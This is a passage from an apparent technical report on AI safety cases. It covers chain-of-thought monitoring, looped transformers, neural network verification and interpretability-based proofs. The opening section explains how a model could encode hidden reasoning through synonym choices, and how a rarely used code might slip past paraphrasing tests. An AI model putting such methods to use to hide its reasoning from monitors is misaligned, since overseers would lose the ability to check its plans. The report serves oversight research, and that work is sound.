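Two examples in the system card suggest where the limits are. When Astra was told not to think about a factual question, it described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. When it had to alternate upper- and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem, it did so, but its calculation was still readable. Recalling a fact needs little depth, whereas the physics problem had several steps. This fits OpenAI's finding that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires.

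The architecture doesn't guarantee that this will last. A writer can often choose between two synonyms, and each such choice can carry one bit. If a model had one such choice per token, an innocent-looking text of 1,000 tokens could store 1,000 bits. Imitating a simple Turing machine takes only a few bits per step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can in theory carry out such computations in their text undetectably, and expect that someone who trained a model to do so would eventually succeed.

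One test for hidden codes is to reword the model's reasoning as the model writes it and see whether performance drops. A good rewording would destroy the code but keep the meaning. Sheffield and colleagues add that a model that used a code only rarely, for one important action, might still pass.

### Loops and reasoning in vectors

The depth limit also depends on the model passing only text from one forward pass to the next, and developers have several designs that pass other information.

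| Design | Opaque serial depth compared with one ordinary pass |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, including text memories and copies that exchange text | The same |
| Transformer with Mamba or DeltaNet layers, which carry a running state between tokens | Moderately higher, because a parallel method can compute the state |
| Looped transformer, which runs its layers k times per token | k times as high |
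| Latent reasoning, which feeds vectors back in place of written tokens, for 1,000 steps | 1,000 times as high |
| Memory that stores vectors for later sessions | No fixed limit |

Some looped designs would also feed the outputs of late layers at previous tokens into a token's early layers. Depth would then grow with the length of the text, as it does for latent reasoning.

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if so, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring could get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

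*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses whether looping is related to hidden reasoning. Raschka thinks Astra writes less because a better model makes fewer mistakes and needs less intermediate text. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but a monitor who needs the text still has less of it to read.

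Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's also doesn't rule out a big increase in depth over OpenAI's models just before Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

### How far the hidden-reasoning claim holds

A developer who discloses a model's architecture can prove an upper bound on the number of steps between readable tokens. For models that carry only text from one forward pass to the next, this bound is thousands of times lower than for a latent-reasoning model that runs for thousands of steps. This difference is a good reason to avoid latent reasoning, and a developer can check the bound before training begins.

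The developer can't prove that a harmful plan needs more steps than the bound allows. For Astra, many tasks that take people several minutes already fit within the bound. Projects that would take people days plausibly still need more steps, but the evidence is that models have failed to do long tasks without writing out their reasoning, or to hide the reasoning that such tasks require.

Depth is also a poor guide to how quickly this evidence goes out of date. The estimated length of task that OpenAI's models can do without writing out their reasoning grew 5- to 13-fold from GPT-5.5 to Astra. If the depth only doubled or tripled, most of the gain probably came from making better use of each pass. A developer who relies on the hidden-reasoning claim would therefore have to repeat the measurement for every new model, even if the architecture hasn't changed.

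## Verifying one trained network on a bounded set of inputs

Form B of an inability claim is that the trained network gives no forbidden output for any input in a chosen set X. It covers only the developer's actual weights, not every setting the architecture allows. Engineers already use programs called *verifiers* to prove such claims about networks that recognise images or give advice to pilots.

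### How a verifier works

Verification usually goes like this:

1. Choose the set of inputs. It is usually a box, meaning that each input number can vary within its own interval. For a photo, the box might contain every image whose pixels differ from the photo's by at most one level of brightness.
2. Write down the property. If the photo shows a cat, the property could be that the network's score for "cat" is always higher than its score for any other label.
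3. Compute limits on the outputs that hold for the whole box. If the score for "cat" always leads by at least 0.2, the property holds for every image in the box, and nobody has to check them one by one.
4. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, search for an input that violates the property. If none turns up, divide the problem into cases and repeat step 3 for each.

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the output

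y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

We want to prove that y is never more than 3. The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because this method treats the two units as independent. One unit outputs 2 only if b is 1, and the other only if b is −1, so they can't both output 2 for the same input.

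A ReLU unit is *active* if its input is positive. Once we know which units are active, y is a linear formula that we can simplify before bounding it:

| Active units | y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a | 2 |
| Only ReLU(a + b) | a + b | 2 |
| Only ReLU(a − b) | a − b | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

So y is at most 2, which proves the claim. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Even a tiny network with 300 units would need a table with about 10⁹⁰ rows.

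### Linear relaxation

We can also keep track of how the units depend on the inputs without splitting into cases. If z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which touches it at both ends of the interval. Replacing both units by their lines gives

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3

The b cancels, which proves the claim without splitting. This method is called *linear relaxation*. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time with lines, until it has a linear formula in the inputs.

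For lower limits, the verifier can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, because none of these lines rises above ReLU(z). The best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the example, slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2a, and 2a can be as low as −2. A verifier called α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. It won the latest annual competition for verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

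### Branch and bound

The lines above can't prove that y is at most 2.5. For that, the verifier has to split, but it needs to split only the cases in which the lines are too loose. This combination is *branch and bound*:

| Case | Upper limit on y | Below 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | a + 2 ≤ 3 | No, so split on a + b |
| a + b ≤ 0 | (a − b)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Yes |
| a + b ≥ 0 | (a + b) + (a − b)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | No, so split on a − b |
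| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | a + b ≤ 2 | Yes |
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≥ 0 | 2a ≤ 2 | Yes |

The verifier doesn't need to split the case a + b ≤ 0 further, so it finishes with three cases instead of four. In a large network, it can skip far more cases.

Each split also gives the verifier a fact about the inputs. Suppose neither unit is active, and a later layer needs an upper limit on a. The box gives only a ≤ 1. But in this case a + b and a − b are both at most 0, so subtracting a multiple of either one can't make a quantity smaller. Subtracting half of each gives

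a ≤ a − ½(a + b) − ½(a − b) = 0

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds such multipliers, written β, into the calculation with lines. Any multipliers of zero or more give a valid limit, so the verifier can search for good ones by trial and improvement instead of running a slow exact solver for every case. α,β-CROWN runs these calculations on graphics processors, and for smaller networks it can also use an exact solver.

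### How hard verification is in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a given property. The problem is in NP because knowing which units are active for such an input leaves only a linear problem, which can be solved quickly.

Verifying a network on a bounded set of inputs is at least as hard as any problem in NP, because we can turn 3-SAT into a network. The clause "x or not y or z" becomes the unit ReLU(y − x − z). If the variables are 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. To exclude fractions, we add the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all the clause units and added terms zero.

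The competition included 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than a second. So here too, NP-completeness is a poor guide to how long a particular problem will take.

Transformers add a difficulty because their input text can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. To verify a property, we can build a transformer that accepts exactly the texts that violate the property, then show that it accepts none.

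No algorithm can decide for every transformer whether it accepts any text, even if the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof uses puzzles about covering an area with tiles. The text lists the tiles, and the transformer accepts it if neighbouring tiles match. An accepted text is therefore a solution to the puzzle, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

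With fixed precision, the question becomes decidable but remains very hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows one reason why. A small transformer with hard attention, whose size grows only polynomially with N, can check that a text counts correctly up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ. With N = 8, the shortest text it accepts would be more than 10⁷⁷ tokens long. A transformer like this could pass every test that people could ever run and still violate the property on some longer text.

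| Network | Length of the text | Deciding whether a bad input exists |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with inputs in a box | – | NP-complete |
| Transformer with precision proportional to log n | Any | Undecidable |
| Transformer with fixed precision | Any | Decidable, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXP |
| Transformer with fixed precision, hard attention and masking | Any | EXPSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory) |
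| Any of these transformers | At most n tokens | Decidable, and in NP if we measure the difficulty relative to n |

A deployed model has both fixed precision and a maximum prompt length, so its verification problem is decidable. The length limit helps more because it excludes astronomically long texts. The complexity in the last row depends on how we measure the maximum length, n. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete relative to n itself, but NEXP-complete relative to the number of digits in n. For a developer with one model and one maximum length, the choice of measure doesn't change the task. We can't tell from either result how long it would take to verify that model.

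### What verifiers can prove today

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition, which had 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 of these problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

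These are α,β-CROWN's results on five groups of problems:

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
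| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. These networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommend a turn. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now takes about two seconds for a typical proof. Much of its success comes from branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses lines but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 properties.

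A network's size matters less than one might expect. VGGNet-16 has by far the most weights in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved 15 of its 18 problems in 9 to 26 seconds each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Some of the 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. In another group, the networks have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs that vary, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems.

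The vision transformers were harder, although they have less than a thousandth of VGGNet-16's weights. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler step. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled after 100 seconds, partly because the designers had removed the problems that a basic method could prove. Attention itself is also difficult to verify, because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and the verifier must approximate each product separately. Gemma 3 27B has more than 350,000 times as many weights as these transformers.

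Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it will probably be less accurate. One group of verification problems uses image classifiers trained this way, including some for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. For changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel's brightness, the best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84% of the unaltered photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that the label was correct and would not change. For changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding network's figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these photos correctly, and a company would be reluctant to accept such a loss of accuracy in its main product.

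### Mistakes in verifiers

A safety case that relies on a verifier also depends on the verifier having no serious bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen entrants for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug.

A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, in about a second each. This might be a large improvement over α,β-CROWN, which reported 123, or some of ACT's proofs might be wrong. We can't tell which from the competition results, because the designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so a verifier that always answered "proved" would also have got a perfect score. ACT received ten penalties on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to write out their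 proofs. Reviewers should ask for this now, because a small separate program could then check each step.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round after each operation, and two computers can get slightly different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. If a proof shows only that the score for "cat" is a billionth higher than the score for "dog", the real network may still output "dog". A developer can avoid this by proving a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on ordinary processors.

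### Guarantees for language models

The guarantees published for language models are much weaker than those for image classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to ordinary verification. It applies to GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019. The aim is to show that the most likely next token stays the same when the vectors that represent a text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of the 50 texts tested.

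These certificates aren't quite proofs. The paper sets the method's safety factor to 2.0 because random tests and deliberate attacks had exposed false certificates with a smaller factor. They exposed none with 2.0, but some might remain. The certified regions are also of little use against an attacker, because they probably contain no text other than the original. The vectors for different tokens are usually further apart than 0.002.

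A language model gives every token a probability above zero. If the program samples from all tokens, no output is strictly impossible, so Form B is false for any forbidden text. A developer could make the program discard unlikely tokens, or could instead prove that the probability of a forbidden answer is small.

*BEAVER* (2025) takes the second approach for one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible answers, using the probabilities that the model gives for each token. Suppose there are three possible first tokens:

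- With probability 0.7, the model writes a token that completes an acceptable answer.
- With probability 0.2, it writes one that completes a forbidden answer.
- With probability 0.1, it writes one that could lead to either.

The chance of an acceptable answer is then between 0.7 and 0.8. Extending the unfinished answer narrows the range. *BEAVER* always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and the paper proves that no method of this type can do better in the worst case by choosing a different order.

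These limits are certain, but useful ones for long answers would take far too much computation. If the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely answer of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Almost all of the probability is spread over far too many other answers to list.

*Lumos* (2025) covers many prompts at once by random sampling. The developer writes a short program that generates random prompts, for example by following links between related questions about a dangerous subject. *Lumos* runs the model on these prompts and calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate. If 300 random prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A developer would need about 30 million prompts without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million.

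*C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output from a model with added safeguards, and the limit holds with a probability the developer chooses. The method can also identify safeguard settings that keep the risk below a given level.

*Lumos* and *C-SafeGen* establish form D, because their guarantees hold for prompts from the same distribution as the sample. A malicious user won't choose prompts at random, and may search for the one in a billion that works.

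### Closeness is easy to define, but help for an attacker isn't

Verification has worked well on images partly because "almost the same image" is simple to define. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can go up or down by one level or stay the same, the photo has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants, and one proof covers them all. But these variants are only one in 10⁵⁹³² of the possible images of that size, and the proof doesn't cover the rest, including a second photo of the same object.

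Distances between texts are much less useful, because an attacker can add a sentence to a prompt, or rewrite it completely, without changing the request. If the attacker can add any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. A verifier could try to cover them with one box, but the box would have to include the vectors of all 50,000 tokens at each of the 20 positions, and the resulting limits would probably be too loose to prove anything.

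Defining the forbidden outputs is harder still, because "helps an attacker" has no mathematical definition. For the flaw-finding claim, F(x) could be the set of working exploits for a program x, but a verifier would then have to work out what the program does with every output the model might give. This definition also leaves out most of the ways a model can help an attacker without writing an exploit, such as pointing to the faulty line of code, explaining an error message or suggesting a better tool.

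Verification also applies only to the exact weights that the developer checked. Fine-tuning changes them, so a form B proof would be little use for a model whose weights are public. Some verifiers, such as NNV, can let the weights vary as well as the inputs, but a proof that covers small changes to the weights would not cover the larger changes an attacker could make by training the model further.

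A more realistic use is to verify small parts of a larger system, such as a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. The two sentence classifiers in the competition are filters of this kind. One is meant to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings, used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

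α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but the property failed in 662 of them. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. The 418 proofs have the opposite weakness. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and the proofs don't cover the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers. A developer could use a verified filter as one part of a control argument, but would still need other evidence that it catches the prompts real attackers write.

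## Using an understanding of the network to shorten the proof

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN apply the same methods to every network, no matter how the network does its task. If we know how a particular network works, we can sometimes write a proof that skips most of the cases. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it uses, and since 2024 some of them have used their findings to write proofs.

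### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. They chose 4 because it was the largest K for which they could still run a model on every input. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, no feedforward network and different random starting weights. On average, these models get 99.92% of inputs right.

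The models use a simple method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, so a 50 gets almost 500 times as much as a 45. It then copies the number that gets the most attention.

Each proof has two parts. One is a short mathematical argument, valid for any weights, that a certain computation never overstates a model's accuracy. The other is a record of running that computation on the model. The record is much longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They compared 102 strategies. One runs the model on every input, and another works like this:

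1. The right answer beats a wrong one if a certain sum, with one term for each number in the input, is positive.
2. Take the input 12, 7, 50, 30. Keep the largest number (50) and the last one (30), and replace the other two by two copies of whichever makes the sum smaller. This gives either 12, 12, 50, 30 or 7, 7, 50, 30.
3. If the model gets both of these right, it must also get the original right.
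4. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes the worst case over their order, which leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number.

The other 100 strategies are variants of a still shorter proof, which considers only two of the three numbers at a time and takes the worst case for the rest.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
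|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points worse. The bound gets worse quickly as the proofs get shorter still.

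The trick in the last row is for quantities that depend on the same number. Suppose we want a lower limit on f + g. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. When y = 2, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The sum is always at least 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, because they come from different values of y. If we first move the average of g for each y into f, then f becomes 10 in both cases and the rest of g is at least −1, so adding the minimums gives 10 − 1 = 9. We need to know which parts of the network vary with which numbers to tell where a step like this will help.

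### Small residues that a proof has to bound

An explanation of a trained network is never exact. In these transformers, a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores: larger numbers get more attention, regardless of which number comes last. Its strength (singular value) is about 7,800, and the next strongest pattern's is 13. But the network stores the scores as a product of several matrices, and a short proof has to avoid multiplying them out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the parts left out combined in the worst possible way, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

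For example, ten thousand errors of 0.001 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but usually to around 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that the errors all have the same sign. In one of the 100 short strategies, using a cruder limit on the errors of a single approximation reduced the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a better understanding of the network would not remove the problem.

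This is especially bad for inability claims. The proofs above show that a network is good at something, and the same method could in principle show that it is bad at something, because it works for any score, including one that counts failures. But a network that can do a task contains a mechanism that researchers can find and use in the proof. A network that can't find flaws in software may have no such mechanism, and the proof would have to show that no combination of its parts happens to produce an exploit.

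### Other tasks and larger models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to networks that combine two shuffles of five objects, like the cup shuffles described earlier. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proofs run three times faster than checking every input, and they guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how these networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either.

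The program that computes the bound doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound but never a false one. A developer could therefore use explanations from an untrusted AI system.

The networks that find the largest number have no feedforward layers, which are harder to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a feedforward layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that each of the layer's 512 neurons computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up these areas to approximate an integral. Since the integral has a known formula, the proof only has to bound how far the rectangles deviate from the curve, which it does without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

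People had to work out each of these explanations by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the original network as a combination of features. The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The paper also trains crosscoders on larger models, including one with 124 million weights. The method gives useful bounds for a single feedforward layer but not for a whole model.

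The reason is again that errors compound. If a layer can amplify differences in its input by a factor of K, the limit on the total error after that layer is

K × (the limit after the previous layer) + (the new error in this layer)

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the limit on the error after ten layers is about 10. Part of each new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. With a crosscoder trained to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's contribution to performance, compared with 10% without that training. But the errors are still too large for a proof about the whole model.

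*BlockCert* (2025) covers parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. It certifies blocks of the network separately and combines the results using a computer-checked theorem. However, the errors in the theorem's formula are measured on sample texts, and the paper assumes a limit on how much each block can amplify them, so it doesn't claim a guarantee for all inputs.

### Finding the part of a network that matters

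To explain how a network does something, researchers usually first look for the subnetwork that does it (they call this a "circuit", though complexity theorists use that word more strictly). *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are NP-hard or worse. For example, it is NP-hard to find a subnetwork with at most a given number of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on just one input. This is still hard when the network has only a few layers, and several kinds of approximate answer are also hard to find.

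It is easier to find a working subnetwork with at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose we remove neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The network works at the start and fails once every neuron is gone, so at some point removing one neuron breaks it. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the subnetwork left just before that point may still contain a huge number of neurons that do nothing useful.

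As with verification, these results concern the worst case and don't rule out success on the networks people train. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) found subnetworks of small image classifiers and proved that they behave like the full network. They used α,β-CROWN to prove that the subnetwork's output stays close to the full network's on every image in a small box. To find a subnetwork, they started from the full network and tried removing one component at a time, leaving it out if the proof still worked.

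They compared this with the usual approach, which tests the subnetwork only on sample images:

| Images | Subnetworks from sampling that stay accurate across the box | Average components, sampling | Average components, with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
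| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the subnetworks found with proofs stay accurate across the box and are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling takes less than a second, but most of its subnetworks fail on some image very close to the ones tested. These failures are a good reason to distrust explanations of larger models that researchers have checked only on examples.

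The proofs still cover only small changes to particular images, and they can't scale beyond what the verifier can handle. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs are limited to small models.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the study by Gross and colleagues, thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable in the long run. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the main difficulty is proving a lack of structure. For example, nobody can prove that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though there is no sign of any pattern that would make one digit more common.

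ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*. These give a best estimate by treating parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and the estimate changes if someone finds a new connection. For the transformers that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

To judge such explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads counts as one bit. The total for an explanation is the number of bits needed to state the patterns it relies on, plus the surprise that remains once we know them. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs 1 for all 256 settings of its eight inputs:

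| Patterns pointed out | Bits for the patterns | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, so it outputs 1 for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation amounts to a proof, because one half always computes the opposite of the other, so the final OR gate always gets a 1. The second explanation is not a proof, but it removes more than half of the surprise.

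ARC hoped that computers could find good explanations of real networks by minimising this total during training. *Competing with sampling* describes the more specific goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Such estimates would matter most for rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

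The results so far are mostly for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method works for networks without attention, on average over random weights and as the layers become infinitely wide. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate.

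The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights each, for testing whether a network can be completely understood. As of January 2026, the largest network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its approach on the idea that if a network has a very surprising property, there is a reason for it that we can identify. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about *reversible* circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

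The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output. The chance that none does is therefore about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, and meets two conditions:

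- For every circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the program accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that it accepts.

If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP = coNP would mean that every 3-SAT formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none, which most theorists doubt. ARC's version is much weaker and still open. Refuting it would prove that P and NP differ. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how to derive a stronger version from ARC's by adding an assumption.

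Even if the conjecture is true, the program can accept circuits that don't have the property. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. ARC estimates that such a circuit has the property with a probability of about 37%. The program has to accept the circuits that do, and the only explanation available is that the first n bits don't change. That explanation applies equally to the other 63%, so the program can accept those too.

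### What a safety case gives up

A safety case that relies on a heuristic explanation could therefore be wrong even if everyone follows the method correctly. In the example with three conditions, suppose the same trigger causes all three and nobody has noticed. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A reviewer can check a proof line by line, but to trust an estimate, the reviewer also has to judge whether the developer has looked hard enough for connections.

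An estimate is also an average over some distribution of inputs. Like the confidence intervals from *Lumos*, it supports form D of an inability claim, and it doesn't cover a user who searches for the worst prompt. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching for the most dangerous distributions and training the model on them.

Even so, an estimate could be better evidence than testing. A developer who has run a million prompts without a failure knows little about failures that happen once in a billion, whereas an estimate could cover them. But the estimation method would first have to work for trained models of a realistic size.

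According to cryptographic theory, a network can also have behaviour that no efficient inspection of its finished weights would reveal. ARC therefore wants to build its explanations during training, while the network's structure is forming.

### Whether AI provers change the cost

AI systems that can prove theorems should make compact proofs much easier to find. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers open since 2008, on the third day of its run. Much of the work by Gross, Wu, Yip and their colleagues was guessing how a network works, finding tricks to tighten the bounds and writing out the argument. An AI system could try thousands of explanations, and a wrong one would do no harm.

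But an AI prover can't find a short proof if there isn't one. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, some networks must satisfy a property without having a polynomial-length proof of it in any proof system. This doesn't tell us whether the models companies train are among them. A proof about a model has to take its weights into account, but reading them all takes only about as much computation as generating one token, so the size of the model alone doesn't rule out a short proof. The errors that a proof has to bound are a more serious obstacle, because there may be no short explanation of why they cancel.

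AI systems might get around this by changing the network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the attention in part of a transformer with an explicit program, so that a solver can check claims about that part for a stated set of inputs. Verifying whole language models is outside the paper's scope. If AI systems could redesign a large model in this way without making it much worse, short proofs might exist for the redesigned model even though there are none for the original.

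Without such a redesign, a developer with a better prover may still be unable to tell why it failed to find a short proof that a model lacks some ability. The model may have the ability, the proof may be too long to write down, or the prover may have missed a short one.

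## Testing for inability by trying to draw the capability out

When developers can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they try to make it show the ability and see whether it still fails. If the model succeeds, the test gives what *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its capabilities, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get from a test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code per month.

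### From an objective to a test score

Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, set out an inability argument for cyber risk as a chain of claims. For the flaw-finding claim, the chain looks like this:

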